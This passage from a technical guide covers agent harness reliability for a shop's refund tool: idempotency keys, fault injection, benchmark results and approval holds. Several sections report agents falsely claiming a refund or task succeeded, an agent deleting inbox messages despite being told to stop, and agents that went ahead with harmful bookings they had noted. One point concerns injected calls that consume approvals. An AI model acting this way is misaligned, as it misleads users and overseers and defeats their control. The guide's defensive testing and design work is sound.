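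The id of the tool call doesn't work as a key either. Pan (2026) describes a customer who paid three times because the agent made three calls to a payment tool, each with its own id. The tool, the backend and the payment processor all handled keys correctly, but they received three different ones. The same can happen with Stripe's libraries, which can create a key automatically and reuse it for their own retries. When the model proposes the refund again, the tool server makes a new call to the library, which may create a new key.

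The harness therefore has to recognise a repeated proposal. For each tool, the shop can list the arguments that identify an intended action. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) includes such a list in every tool's description. For issue_refund, the list would contain the order number and the amount, but not a free-text reason. If the model proposes another 30-euro refund on order 4417 while the first is still "unknown", the harness treats it as a retry and resends the original request. If the model proposes 35 euros instead, the harness should refuse until the outcome of the first refund is known.

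Once the first refund has succeeded, an identical proposal is harder to interpret. Ana may have found a second cracked mug, or the model may be repeating the first refund by mistake. The arguments are the same in both cases, so the harness should ask Ana. The shop could also give each damaged item a claim number and derive the key from it. This prevents two employees from paying the same claim, as long as the shop never pays one claim in instalments.

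Every program between the harness and the payment service has to pass the key on unchanged. If the gateway, the tool server and the payment library each make up to three attempts, one tool call can produce 27 requests. If they all carry the same key, they produce one refund. If the tool server creates a new key for every call it receives, they can produce three refunds, one for each of the gateway's attempts. A tool with several effects, such as a refund followed by an email, needs a separate key for each, which can be the original key with a number added.

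### A key that contains the time

Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, compute the key from the call:

```
k = hash(agent_id, action_type, payload, timestamp_bucket)
```

The payload is the arguments, and the bucket is the current time rounded down to a fixed interval. The harness does not have to store anything, because it can recompute the key from the same call. But the formula can fail in two ways.

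Suppose the buckets are five minutes long. The agent sends the refund at 10:04:50, times out and tries again at 10:05:20. The first attempt falls in the 10:00 bucket and the second in the 10:05 bucket, so they have different keys and the customer receives 60 euros. If the first attempt is equally likely to fall anywhere in a bucket, a retry 30 seconds later crosses a boundary in 30/300 = 10 percent of cases.

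Suppose Ana does want two refunds of 30 euros on the same order, one for each cracked mug, and the agent sends the requests at 10:01 and 10:03. All four inputs are the same, so the keys are too. The service pays once and returns the stored success for the second request. The agent tells Ana that both refunds went through, but the customer receives only 30 of the 60 euros.

Changing the length of the buckets only exchanges one error for the other:

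| Length of bucket | Retry after 30 seconds gets a new key | Genuine second refund after 2 minutes disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 50% | 0% |
| 5 minutes | 10% | 60% |
| 1 hour | 0.8% | 97% |

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues' algorithm avoids the first error within a single call, because it receives the key once and uses it for every retry. The error returns if the harness restarts and computes the key again, or if the model proposes the call again. The algorithm does not prevent the second error. A random key in a stored record avoids both errors but requires one database write per action.

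### Why reading back is not enough

Without a key, the harness could check whether the refund exists and resend the request only if it does not, but Li proves that this cannot always work. The proof compares two situations after a timeout, one in which the request never runs and one in which it runs late.

Suppose the harness checks the list of refunds for up to ten minutes and resends the request if the refund doesn't appear. In the second situation, the original request runs after 15 minutes.

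| Time after the timeout | The request never runs | The request runs after 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 minutes | The list shows no refund | The list shows no refund |
| 10 minutes | The harness sends it again: 30 euros paid | The harness sends it again: 30 euros paid |
| 15 minutes | Nothing happens | The original runs: 60 euros paid |

For the first ten minutes, the harness gets the same information in both situations, so it does the same thing in both. Waiting longer does not help in general, because the delay could be longer still. Li states this in the first proposition, for any policy that relies only on what it observes and any write that is not idempotent and has no key. Suppose the policy always completes the refund within time T when the original never runs. It then pays twice whenever the original is late by more than T + λ, where λ is the time a new refund takes to appear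 in the list. A policy can avoid every duplicate only by sometimes not resending the refund, and then some customers get nothing unless a person steps in.

Waiting works if there is a limit Δ on how late a request can run. The harness waits Δ + λ after the timeout, checks the list and resends the refund only if it is missing. Few services document such a limit, but a shop that runs its own payment service can create one by putting a deadline in each request and having the service reject any request past its deadline. If Δ is two minutes and the list can be up to one minute behind (λ), the harness waits three minutes.

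Li's second proposition is that a key solves the problem without a limit. The harness sends the refund with a key and repeats it with the same key until the service acknowledges it. Every copy has that key, including the delayed original, so at most one of them pays. Repeating the request until it is acknowledged ensures that at least one does, so the refund is paid exactly once. In Li's experiments, none of the 432 late-commit retries that reused the original key produced a duplicate.

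The proof assumes that the service never runs a request twice under the same key, that it returns the original outcome for repeats, and that a batch interrupted halfway resumes where it stopped. Stripe's v1 API meets the first condition only until it deletes the key. If Stripe has saved a 500 error for the key, the harness can't get a confirmation by repeating the request, so somebody has to look up the refund.

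The first attempt needs the key too, because the service cannot connect a retry with the original if the harness adds a key only after a timeout. A key on the first attempt also covers redelivery, where the network delivers one request twice without any error. The harness receives a normal success in that case, so it has no reason to read back.

### Services that accept no key

Many services, including most mail servers, accept no key. The shop then has to use whatever the service does offer:

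| Method | What the service has to offer | Does it prevent a late duplicate? |
|---|---|---|
| Status lookup | A reply that separates "still running" from "failed for good" | Yes, if the reply is reliable |
| Conditional write | A check and a write in one step | Yes |
| Outbox | Nothing | No |
| Compensating action | A way to reverse the write | No, it repairs the damage afterwards |

A status lookup must do more than search for the refund, because "not found" may only mean that the refund has not happened yet. Under the rule in *RetryBench*, a retry without a valid key is justified only if the evidence shows that the first attempt has ended without taking effect and cannot take effect later. The shop should ask the service's operator whether a "failed" status guarantees both.

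A conditional write runs only if a stated condition still holds, for example "refund 30 euros if the total refunded on this order is 0". The original request and the retry have the same condition, and whichever runs first makes it false for the other. This works however late the original arrives, provided nothing lowers the total again. If the condition fails, the harness still has to look up the order, because a colleague may have made the earlier refund for a different reason.

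The shop can use an outbox for email, but it has to choose when the worker marks a message as sent. A crash can lose the message if the worker marks it before sending, or cause a duplicate if the worker marks it afterwards. A second apology does little harm, so marking afterwards is better for ordinary replies. For an email with a voucher code, the shop could create the code once, under an idempotency key, so both copies contain the same voucher.

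A compensating action is a new write that reverses an earlier one, such as refunding a double charge. Li still counts the double charge as a duplicate, because the customer had paid twice until the refund arrived. Ana's case is worse, because the shop has to take money back from the customer to reverse a double refund. The compensating action can also time out, so it needs its own key. If the harness runs it before the delayed original write arrives, there may be nothing to reverse yet.

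If none of these methods is available, the harness should leave the action marked "unknown", block further attempts and give it to a person to resolve.

### The idempotentHint in the Model Context Protocol

In the Model Context Protocol, a hint called idempotentHint indicates that a tool call is safe to repeat with the same arguments. According to a March 2026 post by the protocol's project, a client might retry a failed call if the hint is true. But the hint does not make the tool idempotent. If a developer mistakenly sets it to true on issue_refund, a client that relies on it will retry after a lost reply and issue the refund twice. The post recommends using hints only where a wrong one does limited damage, and leaving guarantees to the systems that enforce them.

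The protocol also has no standard field for a key. In March 2026, MarlzRana (2026) proposed code that would add one to tool calls. A maintainer replied that the software could not add the field before the specification did, and that the specification's developers had deferred keys to a future proposal. The July list of changes does not include a key field. For now, the shop can add an argument for the key to its own refund tool, remove it from the description that the model receives, and have the harness fill it in. If somebody else runs the server, the shop should treat each write as unsafe to repeat unless the operator documents how the tool handles keys.

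### What a key does not protect against

An idempotency key prevents duplicate actions but not wrong ones, and it does not prove that its sender may see the result. Suppose Ana loses access to EU orders while a refund is marked "unknown". When the harness retries, the service may find a stored response with the customer's name and order details. The service must check Ana's current rights before returning that response, and remove any fields she may no longer see. This is also why the permission check comes before the key lookup in the steps above.

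Even if that check denies the retry, the refund may have gone through on the first attempt. The harness should therefore keep the state as "unknown" rather than report "refused, nothing paid", and have someone with the necessary rights look up the result.

Retries can also use up a limit. The Dogwood rule for order totals counts refund requests, so three attempts at one 40-euro refund would add up to 120 euros. The gateway would deny the third attempt, even though the customer has received at most 40 euros. To avoid this, the shop can have the gateway retry behind the policy check, with a separate check of Ana's current rights before each attempt. Alternatively, it can keep the total in the payment service, which can count each key once.

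## Testing what happens when a write times out, arrives late or runs twice

Even if the harness makes one key per refund, the customer can receive 60 euros, for example because the tool server drops the key before it calls the payment service. Ordinary tests would miss this, because the first attempt nearly always succeeds and so the harness rarely retries. The shop therefore has to cause the failures on purpose, which engineers call fault injection, and then check how much the payment service actually paid.

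### Four cases for one refund

The test copy of the shop already has a payment service that records requests without moving money. In front of it, the tester puts a fault injector, a small program that can drop a request, delay it, deliver it twice or discard the reply. The gateway, the tool server and the payment library should run the same code as in production, since each of them may retry a request or replace its idempotency key.

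The test service also writes an effect ledger, a list of every refund that took effect. The tester judges each run by this ledger, whatever the agent reports. Ana asks for 30 euros on order 4417, and the tester runs the request in four cases:

| Case | What the injector does | What the harness receives | Correct outcome with a key | Best outcome without a key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not executed | Drops the request | Timeout | The retry pays 30 euros | The harness stops, and a person finds that nothing ran and pays 30 euros |
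| Reply lost | Lets the refund run and discards the reply | Timeout | The retry returns the stored result, 30 euros in total | A lookup shows the refund, and the harness does not retry |
| Late commit | Holds the request for 90 seconds, then lets it run | Timeout | Only one of the two requests pays, 30 euros in total | The harness stops, and a person waits for the outcome, 30 euros in total |
| Redelivery | Delivers the request twice | Success | The second copy pays nothing, 30 euros in total | None, because the customer receives 60 euros whatever the harness does |

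The first three cases must produce the same error message after the same delay, because the harness could not distinguish them in production.

With a working key, the log of the late commit looks like this:

```
10:00:00  injector holds the request        key 8c1f0a52
10:00:30  harness times out
10:00:31  retry arrives, refund 901 made    key 8c1f0a52   30 euros
10:01:30  held request arrives              key 8c1f0a52    0 euros
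          total refunded on order 4417                     30 euros
```

Here the injector holds the request before the payment service has seen the key. The tester should also delay a request inside the service, after the service has reserved the key. The retry then gets a conflict, and the harness has to wait and retry with the same key. In both tests, the tester reads the ledger only after every held request has run, because an earlier reading would miss a second refund that arrives after the agent has finished.

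Scripted clients with predictable results can check the test itself. A script that retries blindly without a key should pay twice after a lost reply and after a late commit. A script that checks for the refund before retrying should pay twice only after the late commit. Without keys, both should also pay twice under redelivery, while a script that sends the same key with every attempt should pay once in all four cases. If the blind script passes, the injector or the ledger has a bug. Li used 31 tests with scripted agents to check LIMBO, the benchmark behind the experiments on duplicates in the previous section.

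### How often agents duplicate a write

LIMBO simulates six services, which handle social media posts, payments, support tickets, email, database rows and software deployments. It gives an agent a task, such as billing three customers and notifying finance, and attaches one of twelve faults to one of the agent's writes. The agent can advance a virtual clock, ask a simulated operator for help and finish with a report that lists any operations it is unsure about.

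The study covers 25,930 episodes with nine models. Most episodes used a minimal harness, and the rest used three production harnesses: GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and OpenAI's Codex CLI. The table shows the share of minimal-harness episodes with a duplicate. It omits GPT-4.1, which completed only part of its runs.

| Fault | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout, reply lost | 0.5% | 18% |
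| Server error 500, although the write succeeded | 8% | 47% |
| Late commit | 56% | 70 to 71% |
| Redelivery | 74% | 75% |

After a timeout, the frontier models usually checked whether the write had taken effect. This check is enough when only the reply is missing, but it fails when the request is still on its way. In one episode, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish a LinkedIn post, received a timeout, found no post in the listing and published again. The original request took effect 90 seconds after it was sent, so the post appeared twice, and the agent reported the task as completed.

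Pausing before the retry did not help either. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before sending the write again produced a duplicate. Nearly all were using a lagging listing and waited for the documented lag after the error. But the lag only starts when the original request takes effect, and the agents could not know when that would be. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest duplicate rate after late commits, 25 percent. In the same LinkedIn scenario, it asked the operator instead of publishing again.

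Redelivery rates hardly differ between models because the agent receives an ordinary success response and has nothing to decide. The agents completed the task in 99 percent of the episodes in which the write had never run, so they were not keeping duplicates low simply by avoiding retries.

LIMBO's refund tool returns the full charge and rejects a second attempt, so repeating a refund does no harm. The shop's partial refunds are more like LIMBO's charges and emails, which can do harm if repeated.

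### What changes when every write accepts a key

In LIMBO's original version, only two of the eleven writes that are unsafe to repeat accept an idempotency key. Li then changed the services so that all eleven did, and reran four of the models. The agents attached a key in 98 percent of episodes without being told to, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28 to 4 percent. In a further version, software around the tools attached the keys automatically.

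| Fault | Few writes accept keys | Every write accepts a key | Keys attached automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout, reply lost | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Server error 500, although the write succeeded | 21% | 6% | 0% |
| Late commit | 61% | 9% | 7% |
| Half-finished batch | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Redelivery | 74% | 7% | 0% |

With automatic keys, exactly-once success reached 99 percent, meaning that in 99 percent of episodes the agent completed the task without producing any duplicate, even one that it later reversed. That figure is an average over eight kinds of fault, and 7 percent of late commits still led to a duplicate. Li attributes the duplicates that remain with keys to agents that sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key for the retry.

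The choice of harness made little difference. With GPT-5.6 Sol, each of the four harnesses duplicated writes in 35 to 37 percent of the relevant episodes under the original contracts, and in none once every write accepted an idempotency key.

An idempotency key prevents duplicate writes only if the service recognises it. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 12 business workflows and ran each faulty episode alongside an identical one without the fault. The agents completed 83.5 percent of the fault-free runs. When they could do the task, they recovered from a lost reply only 46.7 percent of the time. Attaching keys to every write lowered the duplicate rate only from 53 to 45 percent, because just three of the 12 workflows used a service that recognised keys. In runs with Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, making every service recognise keys raised recovery from 33 to 97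 percent and eliminated the duplicates.

Idempotency keys for single calls also failed when a fault interrupted a write with several steps. On four such workflows, agents that retried never recovered, with or without keys. Checking the state first raised recovery to 26 percent, but every recovery came from one workflow, where the agent could see and complete the half-finished work. If the shop has a single tool that pays a refund and then emails the customer, it needs a fifth test case in which the fault occurs between those two steps.

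### Safeguards that made things worse

Many client libraries retry failed requests automatically, without reporting the retries to the model. Li imitated a common default of up to three retries after a timeout, a server error or a rate limit. Exactly-once success fell from 72 to 50 percent because the library had already repeated the write before the model could check. The shop should find out whether its payment library retries by default and turn off automatic retries for every write that has no idempotency key.

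A way to look up earlier writes can also mislead. Among frontier models, the duplicate rate for writes that are unsafe to repeat depended on what the agent could check:

| How the agent can check the write | Duplicates |
|---|---|
| A listing that is always up to date | 28% |
| A listing that lags behind | 31% |
| No listing | 13% |

These figures cover lost replies, misleading errors, late commits and half-finished batches. Agents trusted a listing when they had one, although even an up-to-date listing cannot show a request that has not run yet. Without a listing, they asked the operator in 87 percent of cases. The low rate in the last row depends on one simulated service and an operator who always knows the truth, so it does not show that a shop should remove its refund list.

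Li also tested a guard that checked for an earlier write before letting an identical one through, and that told the model about this check. Under late commits, GPT-6 Sol then asked the operator in 3 percent of episodes instead of 12, and its duplicate rate rose from 50 to 71 percent. Asking the operator had worked, but the model did it less often and relied on the guard, which could not detect a request still in transit. But on the weakest of the four models, the same guard raised exactly-once success from 59 to 76 percent. The shop has to test such a guard with the model it will run, and the guard's messages should not claim more than the guard can verify.

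The wording of the task also affected the results. Every LIMBO task ends with a sentence asking for each action to happen exactly once. When Li removed that sentence, duplicates rose from 12 to 22 percent on faults that a lookup can resolve, and from 58 to 71 percent after late commits. Ana will not add such a sentence to her requests, so the test should use her ordinary wording. It should also use the production tool descriptions, because duplicates rose from 22 to 34 percent when Li deleted the notes about delays in the listings.

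### A wrapper that checks before retrying

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues report much larger gains from checking first. Their wrapper looks at the state of the service after an unclear error and retries only if the intended change is missing. They tested it with one small model, Gemini Flash-Lite, on two tasks: activating a customer's account and recording an invoice. At the highest fault level, with 25 runs per setting, the results were:

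| Task | Duplicates without the wrapper | Duplicates with it | Success without the wrapper | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate a customer | 72% | 20% | 64% | 100% |
| Record an invoice | 76% | 20% | 96% | 100% |

The comparison is biased towards the wrapper, because the prompt for the other agent told it to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. Li tested a similar wrapper against agents that could decide for themselves. Exactly-once success changed by no more than a percentage point for the three stronger models and rose from 59 to 62 percent for the weakest. Most of the benefit that Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues measured may therefore come from undoing a bad instruction.

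They also ran a version that checked the state but never retried. It produced duplicates in about 20 percent of runs, compared with 28 percent for the full wrapper and 42 percent for blind retries, and it completed slightly more tasks than the full wrapper. There were too few runs to tell whether it really produces fewer duplicates than the full wrapper, but the results suggest that the check accounts for most of the reduction in duplicates and that each retry risks creating another.

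### Waiting compared with keys

Waiting before the check can work if the harness waits long enough. Li tested this with a wrapper that held back any repeated write for a set time and then looked for the original. The test covered two kinds of late commit, one where the original request always ran after 90 seconds and one where the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours.

| Method | Exactly-once success, 90-second delay | Exactly-once success, delay of up to 2 hours | Average time per episode, delay of up to 2 hours |
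|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decides | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 1 minute | 43% | 42% | 2.9 minutes |
| Wait 2 minutes | 99% | not tested | not tested |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 15 minutes | not tested | 71% | 14.3 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour | not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Keys on every write, attached automatically | 93% | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

Waiting works well if the delay is short and known. Here it did better than idempotency keys because some retries did not carry the original key. When delays were long, waiting an hour was enough in only 82 percent of cases.

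Without keys, even the best possible method had limited success. Li built a reference version that could see requests in transit, which no real client can do, and it still achieved only 87 percent exactly-once success across all the faults. The main cause was redelivery to services that accept no key.

### When a retry is justified

A retry can produce the right result by luck. Suppose the refund request times out and the agent sends it again without an idempotency key. If the first request failed, the ledger shows one refund of 30 euros, and a test that checks only the ledger passes. But the agent would have seen the same timeout if the first request had only been late, and its retry would then have paid the refund twice.

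In *RetryBench*, Liu and colleagues therefore judge the decision separately from its result. Let a be the proposed retry, o what the agent has observed and c the guarantees the service gives. W(o, c) is the set of all situations that fit both. The retry is justified if:

```
ProtectedReplay(a, c)  or
for every w in W(o, c): Terminal(w) and EffectFree(w)
```

The first condition holds if the retry repeats the same operation with its original key and the service still honours that key. The second holds if the evidence rules out any possibility that the first attempt is still running or had an effect.

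The benchmark takes one decision from the model after a timeout and an empty search, and replays it in three situations. For Ana's refund, the totals paid would be:

| Decision | First attempt failed for good | First attempt still on its way | Already paid, not yet visible | Justified retry? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | 30 euros | 30 euros | 30 euros | Yes |
| Retry with a different key | 30 euros | 60 euros | 60 euros | No |
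| Leave the outcome open | 0 euros | 30 euros | 30 euros | No retry |

The tasks in *RetryBench* come from software development, such as creating a bug report. As the previous section mentioned, GPT-5.6 Luna often passed over the valid key when the prompt also showed an invalid one. The full results show what it did instead:

| Description of the invalid key | Used the original key | Used the invalid key | Left the outcome open |
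|---|---|---|---|
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 18 of 40 |

If the test had covered only cases where the first attempt failed permanently, 21 of the 40 decisions in the first row would have passed, although only 10 were safe. Counting duplicates is not enough either. Neither description in the other two rows led to duplicates, but with the "unrelated" wording the model left almost half of the tasks unfinished when it had a safe way to complete them.

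The researchers chose the tasks and wordings themselves. New wordings for Luna gave the same overall pattern, but results differed widely between phrases. In a separate part of the study, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 retried 17 to 27 percentage points less often when "retry" came first in the list of options. The shop should rerun its tests after any change to the error messages or options that the model sees.

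Testing single decisions also cannot replace testing whole episodes. In an additional *RetryBench* test, GPT-5.6 Sol left the outcome open in all 128 decisions, but in LIMBO, where it could make up to 40 tool calls, it produced duplicates after 65 percent of late commits. The two tests differ in their tasks and settings, so these results are only a reason not to assume that a model whose first decision is cautious will stay cautious throughout an episode.

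### Reports of success that the ledger contradicts

In 90 percent of the LIMBO episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, and in 80 percent it also listed nothing as uncertain, so Ana would have had no reason to check. The agent is not always to blame. Under redelivery it receives a normal success and has no sign of the second payment, but after a timeout it does have one, so the tester should count the two situations separately.

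Agents also report refunds that never happened. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared the final messages of customer-service agents with the databases they were supposed to change. In airline and retail tasks, the agents claimed success in 45 to 48 percent of failed runs. In some cases, the agent told the customer that a refund had gone to their card when the database contained no refund. The share was 3 percent in telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the result independently, but those tasks also differed in other ways.

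Having a language model read the transcript is a poor substitute for checking the ledger. Advani tested five models as judges and measured how well they separated false claims of success from true ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. None scored above 0.65, even with the full task description. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages as true, and these failed runs contain such messages.

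Model developers have begun to track the problem. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) notes that Anthropic scores false completion claims in its reports on its Claude 5 models, and that OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among misaligned behaviours in its report on GPT-5.6. Instructions may also help. In *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026), Zhu, Xie and colleagues found that agents made substantially fewer reporting errors on 100 tasks with failed tools when they followed a policy that tied their claims to evidence. The shop can also have the harness show Ana the recorded state of the refund, such as "unknown", next to the agent's message, so that this part of the reply does not depend on the model.

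### What to record and what counts as a pass

For every run, the tester saves the ledger, each request with its key, the errors and lookup results the harness received, any handover to a person and the agent's final report. From these, a program can calculate five separate results:

| Result | When it counts |
|---|---|
| Duplicate | The ledger shows more refunds than Ana asked for, even if someone reversed one later |
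| Omission | The refund is missing and the harness has closed the task |
| Unjustified retry | The harness sent the refund again without the original valid key or proof that the first attempt could have no effect |
| False report | The agent reports a completed refund, but the ledger shows none or more than one |
| Unresolved | The harness marked the outcome "unknown" and handed it to a person |

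If the service honours idempotency keys, the shop should require zero in all five rows for the four cases, because repeating the request with the same key settles each of them. If the service doesn't support keys, an unresolved outcome passes as long as the person receives enough information to find out what happened. The shop should still count these outcomes separately, because otherwise a harness that handed every refund to a person would look perfect.

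The tester also needs to record wrong corrections. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes three mistakes a program can make when it does not know whether a write succeeded: repeating it, assuming that it worked, or reversing it blindly. In the shop, an agent might assume that two 30-euro refunds had gone through when only one had, and email the customer to ask for 30 euros back. The ledger of refunds would look correct, so the tester needs a ledger of emails too.

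An idempotency key can prevent a duplicate write without establishing whether the first write succeeded. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, replayed recorded model responses through several versions of a harness and interrupted the service's replies. The simpler versions repeated the write in 66 of 100 trials. A version with keys but no lookup after the fault repeated none, but on the Linux machine the outcome remained uncertain in all 100. Adding the lookup resolved all of them. The test therefore has to check the harness's record against the ledger. If the ledger shows a refund that the harness still lists as "unknown" at the end of the run, recovery is incomplete.

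The harness's storage can fail too. When Xu injected errors into the step that saves evidence of a completed action, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved, because the harness does not close an action without that evidence. Leaving a refund unresolved is safer than closing it without evidence, but the shop should know how many cases its staff would have to resolve if a disk filled up.

As in the permission tests, the tester runs the cases with a script before using the real model. The tester then runs each case several times with the model, because a few successful runs don't rule out rare failures. Each case also needs a run without a fault for comparison. If the agent cannot complete the refund even without a fault, the tester can infer little about recovery when it also fails with one.

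### What simulated services cannot show

LIMBO's percentages apply only to writes that the injector had already disturbed, so they are not rates of duplicates in daily business. Suppose one refund in 10,000 arrives late and the payment service does not accept idempotency keys. At LIMBO's 56 percent, the shop would pay about six refunds twice in every 100,000. Neither the one in 10,000 nor LIMBO's delays come from measurements of real payment services, so the shop has to estimate both from its own logs.

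A simulated service also behaves the way its developer thinks the real one does. If the developer assumes that the payment company keeps keys for 30 days, but it keeps them for only 24 hours, a retry after a weekend outage will pass the test and fail in production. *RetryBench* states a retention period but does not simulate expiry, and Sah and colleagues kept the keys in memory without testing a restart. The simulated operator in LIMBO is more reliable than most colleagues would be. When Li had the operator never answer, the duplicate rate with the guard stayed at 34 percent, but the agents had rarely asked for help in those runs, so the result is weak evidence about tasks that depend on a person.

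The shop can narrow the gap by placing its fault injector in front of the payment company's test environment. It can then discard real replies, send a request twice and check whether the company returns the original refund. To test expiry, it can reuse a key after the documented period and see whether a second refund appears. The test environment may still differ from the live system, so the shop should also compare its records with the payment company's list of refunds every day and investigate any refund that has no matching request from Ana or a colleague.

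## Requiring confirmation for actions that cannot be undone

Neither Ana's limits nor an idempotency key can stop an 80-euro refund to the wrong customer, so a person has to look at the call before it runs. But people approve bad requests, especially when they see many, so the shop has to choose carefully what to ask them.

### Run, delay, preview, hold or forbid

| Treatment | What happens | Where it fits |
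|---|---|---|
| Run | The call goes ahead at once | Reads, and small or reversible writes |
| Delay | The call goes ahead after a few minutes unless someone cancels it | Writes that can wait and that someone will look at |
| Preview | Software lists the effects before any of them happen | Writes that affect many records |
| Hold | The call waits until an authorised person confirms it | Irreversible writes that are large or may come from untrusted text |
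| Forbid | The call never runs | Writes that this agent should never make |

Sometimes a reversible tool removes the need to ask. One task in *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents should ask before acting, lets the agent either delete a file permanently or move it to the trash. An agent that can only use the trash needs no confirmation. Li classes a sent email as irreversible, but the shop can set its mail server to hold each message for five minutes so that Ana can cancel it. Railway's 48-hour recovery period, introduced after the PocketOS deletion, works similarly. A delay requires no confirmation, but it helps only if someone notices the mistake in time.

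A preview helps when the arguments do not show how much a call will do. If the shop adds a tool that refunds every customer affected by a late courier, the call might contain only the courier's name and a date, so the preview should list the customers and the total refund. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reject 39 percent of the plans it presents but 3 percent of its requests to run a single action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). People may read plans more carefully, or plans may contain more to disagree with.

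Untrusted text is harder to build into a rule because almost every support conversation includes a customer's ticket. A rule that held every write after untrusted text arrived would hold nearly every refund. The harness can instead compare the order number and amount in the call with what Ana typed. If she wrote "refund 30 euros on order 4417", the refund runs. If she wrote "deal with this ticket" and the model proposes 45 euros, the amount may come from the customer's text, so the harness asks Ana, who knows what she meant. For refunds above 50 euros, the shop also wants to catch Ana's mistakes, so it asks Carla, the EU team lead.

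| Call | Treatment |
|---|---|
| search_tickets, read_order | Run |
| issue_refund up to 50 euros, order and amount typed by Ana | Run |
| issue_refund up to 50 euros, order or amount from elsewhere | Hold for Ana |
| issue_refund above 50 and up to 100 euros | Hold for Carla |
| issue_refund above 100 euros | Forbid |
| send_email to the customer on the open ticket | Delay for five minutes |
| send_email to any other address | Forbid |

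The shop should settle as many cases as it can with "run" or "forbid", because a rule to ask only postpones the decision. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond the task. One group approved or refused every action. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant asked about an action beyond the task, the second group approved it 66.8 percent of the time, compared with 40.3 percent in the first group. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the second group saw only the actions it had marked "ask". Even so, people in the second group approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that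 ran there.

### Why a "yes" in the chat is not a confirmation

The simplest way to add confirmation is to tell the model to ask "Shall I refund 80 euros?" and to continue if Ana types "yes". Models usually follow this instruction. In *DelegationBench*, they acted without the required approval in only 2 of 600 cases, but nothing outside the model would have stopped those two actions. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but the agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

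Even a genuine "yes" from Ana does not reach the payment service. The service receives an ordinary refund request, in which the model sets the order and amount. The answer may also come from the wrong person. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, recount how an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset. Both confirmations came from the person who had requested the reset, who was not the agent's owner.

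Adding an argument such as confirm=true to issue_refund does not help either, because the model fills it in just as it fills in the amount. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate software through its screens. When asked about the pages they had seen, models with reasoning switched on judged that the agent should stop in 90 to 97 percent of harmful tasks, yet agents often went ahead. In at least 81 percent of one model's harmful runs at the default setting, the agent had written down the problem, such as an MRI booking for a patient with a pacemaker, but still pressed the confirm button and reported success without telling the user about it.

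Kodathala and colleagues conclude that an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent cannot produce the approval and the approval covers exactly the action that runs.

### Confirming one frozen call

When the policy returns "hold" for Ana's 80-euro refund, the gateway stores the complete call and sends nothing to the payment service:

```
{ "hold": "H-310",
  "employee": "ana", "agent": "support-agent",
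  "tool": "issue_refund",
  "input": { "order_id": "4417", "amount_eur": 80 },
  "key": "5d20e9b7",
  "policy_version": "2026-12-04",
  "approvers": "eu_team_leads",
  "expires": "14:00" }
```

The confirmation then has four steps:

1. The gateway computes a digest of this record, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the record changes.
2. Carla signs in to a page that the agent cannot reach. Trusted software fills the page from the stored record and the order database. If the page includes the agent's explanation, it marks the text as unverified.
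3. Carla approves or refuses, and the gateway stores her decision with the digest, her name, the policy version and the deadline.
4. The gateway runs the stored call once, and only if the digest still matches.

Kodathala and colleagues point out that European payment rules have a similar requirement. The code that a customer enters to authorise a remote payment must be specific to one amount and one payee, and changing either invalidates the code.

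*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows why approving a tool is too broad. Suppose Carla's approval covers "the next refund". An injected call for 95 euros on another order could use up that approval, and the gateway would then refuse the refund she had meant to approve. If the approval covers the exact arguments, an injected call can run only when it is identical to the approved one.

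Carla also cannot edit the held call. If she thinks 60 euros is enough, the gateway should cancel the hold and create a new one with a new digest and key. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues set a stricter rule in Agenra, where even identical text needs a new approval if the agent has produced it again.

In the production system that Millstone and colleagues describe, each approval likewise covers one request digest, one approver and one policy version. If nobody approves or rejects a call, it expires and counts as denied. Their experiment did not test this approval process. The released prototype stores a call awaiting approval without some of its details, such as query parameters, and never resumes it.

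A shop that buys its agent software should test the approval step. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent runtimes and could measure in eight of them whether an approval stayed tied to the call it was given for. In four of those eight, the call could still change between approval and execution.

What Carla sees on the approval screen affects her decision. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) compared four approval screens, testing each on 20 people. Every participant judged six harmless and six unsafe requests.

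| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original instruction and a log of all steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
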